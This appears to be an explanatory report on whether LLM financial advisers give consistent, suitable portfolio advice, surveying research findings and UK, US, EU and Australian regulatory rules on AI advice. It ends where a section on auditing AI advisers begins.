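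Ross and Lo tested GPT-4o and three sizes of GPT-5.4, all OpenAI models older than the GPT-6 models in the retest audit. Each model had to build a portfolio from the same 20 products, which ranged from savings accounts to cryptocurrency, and explain its choice.

To find out what drove the choices, they fitted simple models that predict the LLM's allocation from the client's characteristics. They grouped the products into seven asset classes. For each class they used either a random forest (the average of many decision trees) or a ridge regression (a weighted sum that discourages large weights), whichever predicted better on clients left out of the fitting. The fitted model gives each characteristic a weight. Dividing each weight by the total gives shares, *s*, that add up to 1, and the researchers combine the shares into a score:

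feature concentration = *s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *s*ₖ²

The score is 1/*k* if all *k* characteristics matter equally (0.1 for ten characteristics) and 1 if a single one decides everything. For GPT-4o's allocation to stocks, risk tolerance carried 88.2% of the weight. The square of 0.882 is 0.78, the same as GPT-4o's full score, so the other characteristics added almost nothing to it. The simple model predicted about 88% of the variation in that allocation, so it matched GPT-4o's behaviour fairly closely, and random variation between runs could account for at most about 12%.

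Ross and Lo call this pattern "heuristic collapse". They report that stated risk tolerance had 57% to 88% of the weight in most models, though their detailed figures for stocks go as low as 53.5%. Age and timeline had much less weight, and income had very little. The full-size GPT-5.4 spread its weight more widely than the other models.

The researchers ran every model with and without web search. The table shows how much weight risk tolerance had in the stock allocation and the average similarity between two clients' portfolios, on a scale from 0 to 1.

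| Model | Risk tolerance, no search | Risk tolerance, search | Similarity, no search | Similarity, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.2% | 80.8% | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 68.9% | 61.8% | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 53.5% | 62.5% | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.3% | 51.1% | 0.36 | 0.43 |

Search reduced the weight of risk tolerance in the stock allocation for three of the four models. Ross and Lo also report that it raised GPT-4o's concentration score for stocks by 16%, but this does not fit the table. If the largest share is 80.8%, the score can be at most 0.69, below the original 0.78.

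### Why web search made portfolios more alike

The similarity measure, called weighted Jaccard similarity, compares two portfolios product by product:

similarity = sum of the smaller of the two holdings ÷ sum of the larger of the two holdings

Suppose Robin holds 60% in a stock index fund and 40% in corporate bonds, while Sam holds 50% in the same stock fund, 30% in the same bonds and 20% in Treasury bonds. The smaller of the two holdings in each product add up to 80%, and the larger add up to 120%, so the similarity is 80/120, or 0.67. Identical portfolios score 1, and portfolios with no product in common score 0.

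Ross and Lo averaged this figure over every pair of clients. A score of 0.36 means that two portfolios have about 53% of their money in the same products, and a score of 0.43 means about 60%. Search therefore made the portfolios of the typical pair of GPT-5.4 clients noticeably more similar.

The instructions may explain this. The model almost never searched when search was optional, so the researchers required it to look up interest rates, recent market performance and economic conditions, which are the same for everybody, before advising. Ross and Lo think the search results anchored the GPT-5.4 models to a common set of current products.

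Search also led all four models to spread each client's money across more products. This could make portfolios overlap more, but it is a poor explanation for the changes in similarity, because GPT-4o's diversification improved the most and its similarity did not change, while GPT-5.4's improved the least and its similarity rose by 0.07.

Low similarity can result from chance as well as from tailoring to clients' facts, and the measure doesn't distinguish between them. It also treats an S&P 500 fund and a fund covering the whole US stock market as unrelated products, although they hold mostly the same shares. A model that picked between those two funds at random would appear to tailor its advice more than one that always chose the same fund.

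The models' explanations are an even less reliable sign of tailoring. Ross and Lo had two other LLMs compare explanations written with and without search for 100 clients per model. The judges usually found GPT-5.4's explanations deeper and more specific when it used search, even though its portfolios had become more alike. An explanation can mention a client's debts and taxes even if neither affected the portfolio.

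### Whether one dominant input breaches suitability

Ross and Lo argue that suitability depends on both willingness and capacity to take risk, and that LLMs consider almost nothing but willingness. They do not claim to know the right portfolio for anyone, but they argue that no sound method of choosing portfolios should depend on a single input, and they call a recommendation made this way unsuitable by the legal standard.

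Portfolio theory offers a defence of relying on risk tolerance. *Retail Financial Advice* (Foerster, Linnainmaa and colleagues, 2014) explains that in the classic models of the 1960s, differences in risk aversion account for all the variation in how much people should hold in stocks. Later models add age and the riskiness of the client's pay. Ross and Lo acknowledge that Fieberg and colleagues, who tested 32 LLMs on 64 investor profiles in 2025, saw the same reliance and considered it broadly appropriate. However, the theory concerns a person's true aversion to risk, which a ticked box measures unreliably.

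Concentration scores also make the other facts look less important than they are. Suppose a rule sets the stock share at 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% for the four levels of risk tolerance, then adds half a point for each year the client is under 50 and subtracts half a point for each year over. A 25-year-old gets 25 points more in stocks than a 75-year-old with the same risk tolerance. Yet if clients are spread evenly over the four levels and over ages from 25 to 75 in five-year steps, risk tolerance still accounts for 89% of the variance. A random forest's weights behave similarly, so GPT-4o's 88.2% does not prove that it ignored age.

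Sometimes one input should dominate. Whether the client was saving for education had 84% of the weight in GPT-4o's use of tax-advantaged accounts, and the menu included a college savings plan, which is of little use to anyone else. Less concentration can make advice worse. The noise warning in the retest audit made most models rely less on the risk answer, but it also led to more stocks in the portfolios of clients who had refused all risk.

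Ross and Lo go too far on the law, because the rules assess each recommendation against the client's circumstances. An allocation rule based only on risk tolerance can suit many clients, but it fails when a client can afford to lose less than they are willing to risk. Suppose Robin needs $54,000 of the $60,000 for a house deposit next year. Robin's answer about risk is the same as before, but Robin can now afford to lose only $6,000, or 10%. To stay within that limit if stocks fall by 30%, Robin can hold at most 33% in stocks, but a model that uses only the risk answer would still recommend 60%.

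A defensible rule sets one ceiling on the stock share from the client's willingness to take risk and another from their capacity to bear losses, then applies the lower one. For clients with plenty of capacity, the stock share would then depend mostly on their answer about risk, as it should. A firm that knows its model's advice barely changes with time horizon would have no reasonable basis for advising clients like Robin with the house deposit.

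LLMs respond to other facts in some settings. When people mentioned financial hardship, the model studied by Choukhmane and colleagues recommended saving about 10 percentage points less of their income, which makes sense for someone who needs cash now. It lowered the recommended stock share by only about one point. In an older test, Cho and colleagues had Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answer a broker's questionnaire as different people. Its risk score was 8 as a person of below-average wealth and 31 as a person of above-average wealth, about the same difference as between a "risk-averse" person (10) and a "risk-seeking" one (34). LLMs seem to take wealth into account when assessing risk, but they may give it less weight when people state their risk tolerance directly.

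### The same advice in 21 countries

*One Advisor for the Whole World?*, a 2026 working paper from the Frankfurt research institute SAFE, put the same portfolio problem to leading LLMs in 21 countries, using each country's own language. The advice was nearly the same everywhere, even though the explanations referred to local conditions. The advice varied more between models than between countries.

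Some uniformity across countries is right, since a person's tolerance for loss does not depend on where they live. But taxes, interest rates and state pensions differ between countries, and advice should reflect them. Someone with a generous state pension already has a secure income for life, much like a large holding of bonds, and can usually bear the risk of holding more stocks in their own savings than a similar person without one.

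The study also found that the models did not account for the household's balance sheet even when the prompt stated it. Suppose Robin also owes $20,000 on a credit card at 20% interest. Paying off that debt earns a guaranteed 20%, far more than anyone can expect from stocks, so the debt should change the advice completely. The models tended to follow the conventions of retail financial advice rather than the recommendations of academic finance.

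### How much human advisers tailor their advice

Real clients of human advisers don't get closely tailored portfolios either. In a 2017 study of Canadian households, Foerster and colleagues found that the adviser's identity explained considerably more of the variation in portfolio risk than a broad set of client characteristics did. The study covered 5,920 advisers and 581,044 clients, according to Alpha Architect's summary, *Retail Financial Advice* (2017).

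In the 2014 version, which used a larger sample, advisers adjusted to their clients. The least risk-tolerant clients held 40% in risky assets on average and the most risk-tolerant held 80%, and the share fell by 5 to 10 points as retirement approached. But all the recorded client characteristics, including risk tolerance, age, time horizon and income, together explained only 13% of the variation in the risky share. Adding the adviser's identity raised this to 32%. Moving from an adviser at the 25th percentile to one at the 75th changed the risky share by 20 points, or $12,000 of Robin's savings.

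Cautious people might choose cautious advisers. To separate a client's lasting traits from the adviser's style, the researchers looked at clients who had switched advisers. The clients' traits explained 30% of the variation, and adding the adviser raised it to 45%. For advisers who invested through their own firm, the adviser's own portfolio was by far the best predictor of the clients' portfolios.

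The adviser's taste in investments is irrelevant to the client, so this is a large amount of unwanted variation. Some of the unexplained 68% isn't noise, because advisers learn things about clients that no database records, and clients don't always follow advice. These factors also make it unfair to compare the 13% with the 88% that a simple model predicted for GPT-4o, which knew only each client's written profile.

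Giving humans and LLMs the same clients allows a fairer comparison. In the King's College London experiment, most AI setups recommended safer portfolios than the professional advisers did, with less variation between clients and less response to differences in their circumstances. One GPT-5.2 setup closely matched the overall distribution of the humans' recommendations, but a model could do that and still give a cautious client's portfolio to a bold one.

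An earlier draft of the study, Baeckström and Matkovskyy (2025), in *Financial advice behavior*, describes this clustering as compression. When the researchers fitted a line relating the AI's choices to the humans', the slope was below 1. With a slope of 0.75, for example, the AI would place two clients three portfolios apart if the humans placed them four apart. The human advisers worked in private banking and answered in late 2019 and early 2020, so both the clients and the period were unusual.

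Tailored advice from humans also costs money. In the King's study, £100,000 grew to about £230,700 over 20 years under the average human recommendation and to £189,100 under the most cautious AI. A 1% annual fee reduced the human figure to about £190,300. The Canadian clients paid nearly 2.7% a year. For many people, a roughly suitable portfolio at a low price may be worth more than a carefully tailored one.

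Results from another research group seem to contradict the compression finding. Rumpf, Haliassos and colleagues (2024), in *Do Financial Advisors Have Different Beliefs than Lay People?*, asked professionals and ordinary people what share of a portfolio to hold in stocks for invented investors assigned at random. Both groups responded to the investors' characteristics broadly in line with portfolio theory, and professionals responded more. Both were also influenced by their own portfolios. Bakshi and colleagues report that in a 2026 follow-up, an LLM's advice responded to stated risk tolerance about three times as strongly as either group's advice did.

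Both results can be right if LLMs respond strongly to an explicit risk level and weakly to everything else. In the King's study, the adviser had to judge clients' attitude to risk from descriptions of their wealth, experience and lifestyle. Without a stated risk level to rely on, a model may default to a standard, cautious portfolio. Neither study tested this explanation.

### Fixed rules for the portfolio, an LLM for the conversation

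A firm can keep the LLM away from the figure altogether. The process would run like this:

1. The LLM talks to the client and records the facts in fixed fields, such as loss limit, goal, time horizon, income and debts.
2. The client checks the recorded facts and corrects them.
3. Ordinary software calculates the stock share by a published rule.
4. The LLM explains the result but cannot change the figure.

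If a rule picks the middle of the suitable range, Robin and Sam both get 56%. The calculation has no sampling variance, and a demographic cue can affect the figure only by changing what the LLM records. The explanation can also be accurate, because it can state the steps the software took.

Companies already sell something close to this. Origin's *AI vs Human Financial Advisors*, which is the company's own marketing, describes a service that pairs LLMs with software for the arithmetic and checks every output for compliance. Exact arithmetic does not mean that a fixed rule chooses the portfolio.

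Some of the inconsistency would move to the first step. Suppose Robin writes that losing "a fifth or so, ideally less" would be bearable. If the LLM records 20%, the ceiling is 67% and the recommendation is 56%. If it records 15%, the ceiling is 50% and the recommendation is about 48%, or roughly $5,000 less. But Robin can see and correct a recorded loss limit, whereas nobody can see how an LLM weighed a phrase when choosing a percentage.

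Like a robo-adviser's form, the design also leaves out any information that has no field. Robin might mention that a parent may soon need full-time care, and that providing it would mean giving up work for several years. An LLM could take this into account if it chose the portfolio itself instead of leaving the choice to a fixed rule. The firm could add a field for unusual circumstances and send clients who have them to a human adviser. A rule may also make clients' portfolios more alike. Baeckström and Matkovskyy cite research showing that Vanguard's automated service, which also uses human advisers, improved diversification but made portfolios more uniform.

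Switching to fixed rules may reduce tailoring less than it first appears. An LLM that gives 88% of the weight to a single answer makes little use of the rest of the conversation, and a rule with four or five inputs could easily respond to more of the client's situation. The case for fixed rules is weaker for models like the full-size GPT-5.4, which used more of the profile, and would weaken further if newer models reliably accounted for debts and time horizons.

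Baeckström and Matkovskyy prefer a different hybrid, in which the AI drafts the advice and a professional can override it. Overrides would catch the case of Robin's parent, but they would also bring back the adviser's own taste, which mattered more than the client's recorded characteristics in Canada. A firm could limit that influence by requiring a written reason about the client for each override.

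An LLM's advice depends on the information it gets from the conversation. Ross and Lo cite an experiment in which LLM advisers matched humans at drawing out clients' preferences. When the LLMs got those preferences wrong, their advice had little effect or steered people towards unsuitable assets. Participants preferred an LLM with an extroverted personality and trusted it more, even though it gave worse advice.

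Client satisfaction is therefore a poor check on whether the LLM has understood the client. ESMA's advice to ask clients what loss they would accept applies here too. Few people would notice an error in "moderate risk tolerance", but Robin, whose limit is $48,000, would probably object to a summary that said "you could accept your $60,000 falling to $40,000 in a bad year".

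## Which AI tools the rules cover and what regulators expect

Suitability and fair treatment rules bind firms that need a financial licence. If Robin asks Era for advice and Sam asks ChatGPT, only Robin's adviser has to follow these rules. The regulatory perimeter separates activities that need a licence from those that don't. It depends on what a business does, whatever technology it uses. A licensed firm is therefore responsible for its AI's advice as it would be for an employee's, while a general chat assistant may give very similar advice outside the perimeter.

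### When a recommendation needs a licence

*The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a report on AI in retail finance that the FCA's board commissioned, explains that in Britain a business needs FCA authorisation if it carries on a listed activity, in relation to a listed product, "by way of business". The Treasury sets this boundary, and the FCA can only recommend changes to it. Advising on investments is a listed activity, and doing it without authorisation or an exemption is a crime.

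British law has two definitions of investment advice. A licensed firm generally gives regulated advice only when it makes a personal recommendation, meaning one that it presents as suitable for the client or bases on the client's circumstances. For everyone else, the definition covers any advice on the merits of buying or selling a particular investment. An unlicensed company can therefore give regulated advice by making a remark that would not count as regulated advice from a bank.

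Under either definition, the advice must concern a particular investment, such as "put $36,000 into this index fund." "Hold 60% in stocks" is generic advice, so neither definition covers it. A chat assistant can give both kinds of advice in a single reply.

The American test is wider on this point. The Investment Advisers Act covers anyone who, for compensation, is in the business of advising others about securities. SEC staff have long said this includes advice on the merits of securities compared with other investments, so advice can be covered even if it names no particular fund. The Act excludes publishers, and the Supreme Court read that exclusion in *Lowe v. SEC* (1985) as protecting genuine publications that give impersonal advice. A newspaper column on retirement saving qualifies, but a reply that uses Robin's linked bank accounts is hard to describe as impersonal. Chat companies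 tell users that they are not fiduciaries, but a disclaimer doesn't settle a company's status, which depends on its conduct.

### The Mills Review and the FCA's answer

Sheldon Mills, an FCA executive director, concluded in July 2026 that the British framework is broadly sound but that general chat assistants make the regulatory perimeter, the boundary between regulated and unregulated activities, harder to apply. These assistants influence people's decisions without clearly carrying on a regulated activity, so a user who is harmed may have no protection. Licensed firms complained to his review that the rules stop them from giving personalised support that unlicensed platforms can give freely. Mills also expects referral fees and paid placement to blur the boundary further. If a chat company earned a fee whenever a user bought a fund it had suggested, its business would closely resemble a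 broker's.

The review asks the FCA to study how people use general assistants for savings, investments, pensions, mortgages and debt, and to finish within three to six months, by early January 2027. The study would also examine how the line between advice and guidance works in a conversation and when a general tool gives advice by way of business. In the longer term, Mills wants the FCA to ask the government for more powers. One option is the Designated Activities Regime, which lets the Treasury bring a specific activity under FCA rules without requiring full authorisation. Another is to let the FCA directly enforce general consumer law, which the Competition and Markets Authority enforces now.

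Mills gives two warnings that bear on consistency between clients, though this is not one of the review's main subjects. Firms that rely on the same few models may behave alike, which would narrow the range of outcomes for consumers. More personalised decisions are also harder to compare across consumers, which makes bias harder to spot. Both could happen at once if a model gave everyone similar portfolios but added so much personal detail to each that nobody noticed a small, systematic gap between men and women.

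The FCA presented the review's seven recommendations as matters for its board and executives to consider. Jessica Rusu, its chief data, information and intelligence officer, responded more fully on 19 October in a speech titled *Building the future of finance in the age of AI*. According to EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026), the FCA is building six of the seven into its existing work. The FCA considers general-purpose chatbots to be outside its remit, but tools built specifically to give financial advice would probably fall within it. Rusu asked providers of general tools for clear and consistent disclaimers but did not set a deadline.

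Many users misunderstand what protection they have. In an FCA survey of 666 UK adults aged 18 to 40 who held investments or were considering them, 44% of the younger respondents believed that financial information from AI was regulated. In the larger Yonder survey, only 40% recognised that someone who took investment advice from a general AI tool would have no formal route to compensation. A disclaimer might correct both mistakes, but it would not change the advice. Robin and Sam could read the same disclaimer, and Robin could still be told to hold 60% in stocks and Sam 10%.

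Rusu said the FCA's answer was to clarify the existing boundary rather than simply expand its remit (Professional Adviser, *FCA*, 2026). Three days later, Sara Woodroffe, the FCA's head of consumer investments, said the regulator would not advocate legislative change on AI (Professional Adviser, *FCA stands firm on not advocating for legislative change on AI*, 2026). Her position is hard to reconcile with Mills's long-term recommendation, since the FCA would need the government's help to gain new powers. It leaves the FCA asking AI companies to cooperate. Grice (2026), in *FCA sounds the alarm on rise of unregulated AI financial advice*, describes the speech as a call for providers to go further in protecting consumers.

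Some tools are also hard to classify as general or purpose-built. OpenAI's US finance feature, which is part of a general assistant, gives advice based on users' linked bank accounts. If OpenAI offered it in Britain, the FCA would have to decide whether to treat the assistant or the feature as the tool.

### Fatchett's objection

The lawyer Gareth Fatchett (2026) argues in *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?* that the FCA's starting point, that users of general-purpose models are not receiving regulated advice, "deserves serious scrutiny". To test it, he and his colleagues asked a selection of widely available models for financial advice. He accepts that there are legal complications.

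The wording of the law supports his case. The wider definition of advice applies to unlicensed companies, and it covers an assistant that advises on the merits of a particular investment. An assistant may well name a fund when a user asks which one to buy. The lack of a human adviser is no defence, since regulators already treat robo-advice as advice. A provider that charges a subscription is plainly running a business.

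Even if a reply reads exactly like a licensed adviser's, two points about the provider could each defeat a claim. The Treasury's order on the meaning of "by way of business" covers a company only if it carries on the business of advising, and a provider could answer that its business is a general assistant that sometimes discusses money. Many providers are also foreign, and British law excludes some advice that an overseas company gives to people who approach it without being solicited.

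The disagreement is about whether the need for a licence should depend on the content of the advice or the nature of the provider's business. Fatchett's argument about content is strong, and it will get stronger as assistants name more products and handle more of the client's data. But the FCA has a practical reason to resist it. Providers who faced a licence requirement might block questions about investments. By Mills's figures, only about 9% of UK consumers take traditional regulated advice, so most people who lost those answers would not go to a human adviser.

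Whether an AI tool falls inside the regulatory perimeter matters a great deal for the consistency of its advice. Inside it, a firm must collect information about a client's circumstances, keep its advice within the range suitable for that client, and check whether some groups of clients get worse outcomes. Outside it, British clients are protected mainly by general consumer law and the Equality Act, neither of which requires a company to test whether its answers stay the same.

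### Targeted support

Since April 2026, licensed British firms have been able to offer targeted support, a middle option between general information and full personal advice. A firm defines a group of customers with common characteristics, prepares a suggestion for them and offers it to everyone who fits. The suggestion must suit the group, but the firm does not assess each member's full circumstances as it would for personal advice. Mills notes that targeted support covers pensions and investments and that its recommendations remain general.

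Consistency is part of the design. Suppose a firm defines a segment as customers aged 40 to 49 who have at least 20 years until retirement and keep more than £50,000 in cash. If Robin and Sam hold their money in pounds, both fit the segment and get the same suggestion. A model does not generate the suggestion at random, and neither client can change it through their wording.

A suggestion made for a whole segment fits individual customers less closely. If customers in the segment would accept losses of between 10% and 30% in a bad year, and stocks fall by 30% that year, the most they could hold in stocks ranges from 33% to 100%. A suggestion that respects everyone's limit can be no higher than 33%, well below the 45% that Robin needs to reach the savings goal. The firm can split the segment by asking customers what losses they would accept, but each further question brings it closer to personal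 advice, and each new boundary puts some similar customers in different segments.

An LLM could still bring back some of the inconsistency if it sorted customers into segments. Suppose it reads each customer's conversation and puts people like Robin in a cautious segment on 5% of runs. Two such customers then get different suggestions 9.5% of the time (2 × 0.95 × 0.05). But the list of segments is short, so the firm can see every possible error in advance and check the sorting with a few fixed questions.

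Mills suggests that the FCA might later adjust targeted support to let firms use AI to tailor suggestions more to each person, once models make fewer mistakes. That would help Robin get a better-fitting suggestion, but Sam would no longer be guaranteed the same one.

### What the FCA expects of licensed firms

The FCA has not written separate rules for AI. On the day of Rusu's speech, it published *AI in financial services* (2026), a page of good practice and areas for improvement. According to the Latham & Watkins analysis in LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026), the page covers the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience. The House of Commons Treasury Committee had called for practical guidance by the end of the year because firms struggled to apply general rules to new uses of AI.

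EconoTimes reports that the published examples include testing results across customer groups. This is closer to a check on unequal advice than most guidance elsewhere, although the examples create no new requirements. They also concern outcomes by group, so a firm could follow them closely without ever running the same client's profile twice to see whether the advice changes.

Firms also have to measure customer outcomes sensibly. CMS's *FCA Review*, a law firm's summary of the regulator's work on monitoring under the Consumer Duty, reports that some firms used operational figures, such as conversion rates or completed reviews, in place of customer outcomes. Such a firm could record Sam's 10% in stocks as a success because Sam finished the questionnaire and opened an account.

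A firm that buys its model from an AI company remains responsible for the service, and under the Senior Managers Regime a named executive is accountable for each area of the business. The FCA repeated this for AI agents, which take actions as well as recommend them, in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), published on 24 November. Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) reports that obligations stay with the firm and its senior managers. David Rundle of the law firm BCLP argues in Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026) that AI exposes a gap in senior managers' accountability.

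Inconsistent advice matters more when an AI agent can act on it. Mills finds that the existing framework works well when AI recommends and a person decides, but is strained when the AI acts within limits the client has agreed. If Robin's recommended stock share changes from 60% to 50% between two runs, a person may notice and ask why. An agent with authority to rebalance would sell $6,000 of stock funds without asking.

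### American guidance on robo-advisers

SEC staff issued guidance on robo-advisers in February 2017, when the term meant software that applied fixed rules to a client's questionnaire answers. The guidance explains how staff thought the fiduciary duty applied, but it is not a rule. Staff said firms should tell clients that an algorithm manages their account, what assumptions it uses, where it may fail and how much people oversee it. Firms should also test the code before using it and periodically afterwards, make sure that changes to it do not harm clients, disclose changes that may materially affect portfolios, and supervise any outside company that develops it.

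One early remedy in the guidance is for the software to alert clients whose answers appear to contradict each other, or to flag the answers for staff to follow up. This would catch Robin asking for high growth and no losses on the same form, but it would miss a change from "moderate" in March to "cautious" in April unless the firm also compared the two forms.

In November 2021 the SEC's examiners reported that nearly all of the electronic advice firms they had examined had received a deficiency letter. Some firms based their advice on only a few facts about each client, and many did not test whether the platform's advice matched clients' objectives. Some had no written procedures for supervising the platform, which the examiners said raised the risk of unintended and inconsistent results. This is one of the few times an American regulator has named inconsistency as a danger in its own right.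 However, the examiners had in mind inconsistency caused by coding errors and unusual markets, whereas an LLM gives inconsistent results even when it works as its designers intended.

The examiners also described better practice at some firms, which tested their algorithms at least quarterly, restricted who could change the code and warned compliance staff before any substantive change. A firm that uses an outside company's LLM can run quarterly tests but can't restrict who changes the model, and it may learn of a change only from the provider's announcement or its own tests.

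In July 2023 the SEC proposed rules on "predictive data analytics", its term for technology that predicts or guides investors' behaviour. Firms would have had to find conflicts of interest in such technology and eliminate them or neutralise their effect. They would also have had to test the technology before first use and after each material change, and keep written records. The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025. The rules would have dealt with a model that steered Robin into the firm's own expensive funds, but would have allowed a model without a conflict to recommend 50% on one run and 60% on the next.

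The SEC's examination priorities for fiscal 2026 still included automated advice. Examiners planned to check whether algorithms produce advice consistent with the investor's profile. Here, as in the suitability rules, "consistent" means that an individual recommendation fits the client who receives it.

FINRA gave generative AI its own section in its 2026 oversight report, published in December 2025. The report creates no new duties, but FINRA's existing rules on supervision, communications and record-keeping apply to the technology. FINRA suggests that firms test for privacy, integrity, reliability and accuracy. It also suggests that they log prompts and outputs, track which model version they used and when, and have people review outputs, with regular checks for errors and bias. It warns that AI agents may act without human approval or beyond the user's intentions, and that their many steps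 can be hard to trace.

Those logs would help a firm work out why Robin and Sam got different answers, but only if somebody compared the two records, which FINRA does not suggest.

### ESMA's statement and Australia's RG 255

ESMA's statement of 30 May 2024 on AI in retail investment services covers both the tools that firms adopt officially and assistants such as ChatGPT that staff use with or without their managers' approval. So the rules still apply when a human adviser copies Robin's details into a chatbot and passes on the answer. The firm's management remains responsible for decisions whether people or AI tools make them.

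For investment advice, ESMA expects firms to test algorithms and their results for accuracy, fairness and reliability in different market conditions, and to run periodic stress tests. Records should cover how the firm uses AI in decisions, the data sources, the algorithms and any changes over time. "Reliability" could include giving the same answer to the same client, and "fairness" could include comparing groups, but ESMA sets no method or threshold for either. ESMA is clearer in its older suitability guidelines, where it tells firms to monitor automated assessments for consistency.

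Australia's regulator, the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), went into more detail in Regulatory Guide 255, first issued in August 2016. A licensed firm that gives digital advice should have:

- documents that set out the purpose, scope and design of its algorithms
- a written test plan, with test cases, results and a record of how it fixed defects
- controls on changes, and the ability to reconstruct any change over a seven-year period
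- a way to suspend the advice if it finds an error
- a qualified person who regularly reviews samples of the advice

If a firm's tool uses fixed rules, meeting the seven-year requirement is enough to make its advice repeatable. The firm can restore the code from 2021, enter Robin's answers and get the 2021 recommendation again. With an LLM from an outside supplier, the firm can record which version answered on which day, but it can't restore a model the supplier has retired. To keep to the spirit of the guide, it would have to store each prompt and reply, or choose a model it can keep on its own machines.

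Sample reviews have a similar limit. If 2% of recommendations are unsuitable, a reviewer who reads 50 has a 64% chance of seeing at least one (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). A reviewer who judges each file separately won't notice that two suitable answers, 50% for Sam and 60% for Robin, came from the same facts.

ASIC has since looked at AI more generally, in an October 2024 report on 23 licensed firms and 624 uses of AI. The report found that nearly half of the firms had no policies that considered consumer fairness or bias. The uses ranged across banking, credit, insurance and advice, and the finding is about the firms' governance, so it is only indirect evidence about recommendations.

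### Investment advice under the EU AI Act

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists high-risk uses, and two concern retail finance: assessing people's creditworthiness, and assessing risk and setting prices for life and health insurance. Investment advice is not on the list. Listed systems that profile individuals are always high-risk, but profiling does not make an unlisted use high-risk, so an AI adviser that profiles its clients is still not high-risk under Annex III.

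High-risk systems must achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness and "perform consistently" in those respects throughout their life. Their developers must examine training data for biases that could lead to discrimination. The systems must keep automatic logs, and people must be able to oversee them and override their output. The consistency requirement is the closest any of these texts comes to a legal duty of consistency for AI, though it concerns steady performance and does not guarantee that each person will get the same answer twice.

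A bank therefore has to meet these duties when it uses an LLM to score Robin for a mortgage, but not when it uses the same model to advise Robin on $60,000 of savings, though it must still follow MiFID II. One defence of this difference is that refusing a loan denies a person credit, whereas a client can ignore advice. Another is that investment advice already had detailed conduct rules, though lending has conduct rules too, which weakens this argument.

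Some lighter duties still apply. Since August 2026, companies must design chat systems so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious. The Commission can also add uses to Annex III within the areas already listed there. Those areas include access to essential private services, so the Commission could later add advice without a new law.

### The documents side by side

The table shows what firms should do under each document from outside Britain. All of these documents are relevant to investment advice today, except those marked as withdrawn or limited to high-risk systems.

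| Document | Testing | Version changes | Records | Human review | Repeatable answers | Comparing groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEC staff guidance, 2017 | Before launch and periodically | Check for harm, disclose material changes | General rules | Disclose how far people oversee accounts | No | No |
| SEC examination findings, 2021 | Quarterly tests as good practice | Warn compliance staff | General rules | Supervise the platform | No, but inconsistent results named as a risk | No |
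| SEC proposal, 2023 (withdrawn) | For conflicts of interest | Test again | Written evaluations | No | No | No |
| ESMA statement, 2024 | Accuracy, fairness, reliability | Record them | Data, algorithms, decision processes | Management responsible | Not stated | Fairness, with no method |
| FINRA report, 2026 | Accuracy, reliability, integrity, privacy | Track the version used | Prompts and outputs | People check outputs | No | Bias checks, with no method |
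| ASIC RG 255, 2016 | Written plan, cases and results | Able to reconstruct for seven years | Design, tests and changes | Qualified person samples advice | No | No |
| EU AI Act (high-risk systems only) | Against set measures | Keep documentation current | Automatic logs | People can override | Consistent accuracy | Check data for bias |

None of these documents requires a firm to give the same answer when it runs the same client again. The older ones didn't need to, because they were written for software that does so automatically. The newer ones were written after LLMs arrived but still use only general terms such as "reliability". Even so, a firm could find it hard to meet the testing requirements without reruns. If a model gives a client unsuitable advice on 2% of runs, a test that runs each profile once will usually miss the problem for any given client.

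Regulators give slightly more guidance on comparing groups of customers. The FCA goes furthest, since its examples and the Consumer Duty set an expectation that firms look at results for different groups. ESMA and FINRA mention fairness or bias but do not specify which groups to compare, what to measure or how large a difference should cause concern. International bodies have not filled these gaps. Mills describes recent work by IOSCO, the global association of securities regulators, and the Financial Stability Board as initial resources, not comprehensive standards.

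### Enforcement and official tests

No regulator appears to have penalised a firm because its AI gave similar clients different advice. The American cases against automated advisers have mostly concerned what firms told clients. In 2022 three Charles Schwab companies paid $187 million after the SEC found that their robo-adviser held clients' money in cash in a way that earned money for the firm but left clients worse off under most market conditions. Because the portfolios followed set rules, the service could be consistent and still serve clients badly.

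In 2023, the SEC found that the robo-adviser Betterment had changed, without telling clients, how often its software scanned accounts for tax savings, and that coding errors had stopped the software from harvesting tax losses for some clients. More than 25,000 accounts lost about $4 million in potential tax benefits, and Betterment paid a $9 million penalty. The coding errors gave clients with similar accounts different results, but the legal violations were misleading statements and weak compliance procedures.

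Changes to models can also lead to penalties, as a case outside retail advice shows. In January 2025 two companies in the Two Sigma group, a quantitative investment manager, agreed to pay $90 million after failing to fix known weaknesses in the controls on their trading models. An employee had made unauthorised changes that helped some funds and hurt others, and the firm repaid $165 million to the clients that lost out. The first cases to focus on AI, against the advisers Delphia and Global Predictions in 2024, were about exaggerated claims to use it, and the two firms paid $400,000 in total.

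Lawyers expect the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) to act on failings in the use of AI that it has detected at more than 200 financial companies, according to Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings*. Their prediction covers AI use across the industry and does not single out unequal or inconsistent advice.

Official tests of consistency are almost as rare. FINRA's 2016 report on digital advice reproduced a comparison by the research firm Cerulli, in which seven digital advisers chose portfolios for the same hypothetical 27-year-old saving for retirement. The share in stocks ranged from 51% to 90%, a difference of $23,400 on savings of $60,000. FINRA did not treat the spread as a breach. The comparison covered different firms, each free to choose its own method, and did not test whether any one firm would treat two clients with the same profile alike.

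Regulators know how to test advice with invented or recruited clients. In 2012 ASIC reported on 64 pieces of retirement advice that real consumers had obtained from human advisers, and rated 39% poor and only two good. Its reviewers graded each piece against that client's needs, so two clients in the same position could have received very different advice, with both pieces passing.

AI Live Testing, in which the FCA works with firms that are trying out AI systems, is probably Britain's best opportunity for an official test of consistency. The FCA (2025) planned two groups of about five to ten firms each, starting in October 2025, and promised an evaluation report after roughly 12 months. The regulator could run the same client profiles through every advice system in a group several times, but it has not announced a plan to do this.

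## How to audit an AI adviser for consistency

To audit an AI adviser for consistency, an auditor sends it clients whose details the auditor controls and compares the recommendations with one another. The auditor doesn't need to know the right portfolio for each client. A firm can audit its own service this way, and a regulator or researcher can do it from outside. Researchers used the method on people long before they used it on software, at first to look for discrimination in hiring and housing.

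### What testers found in Boston

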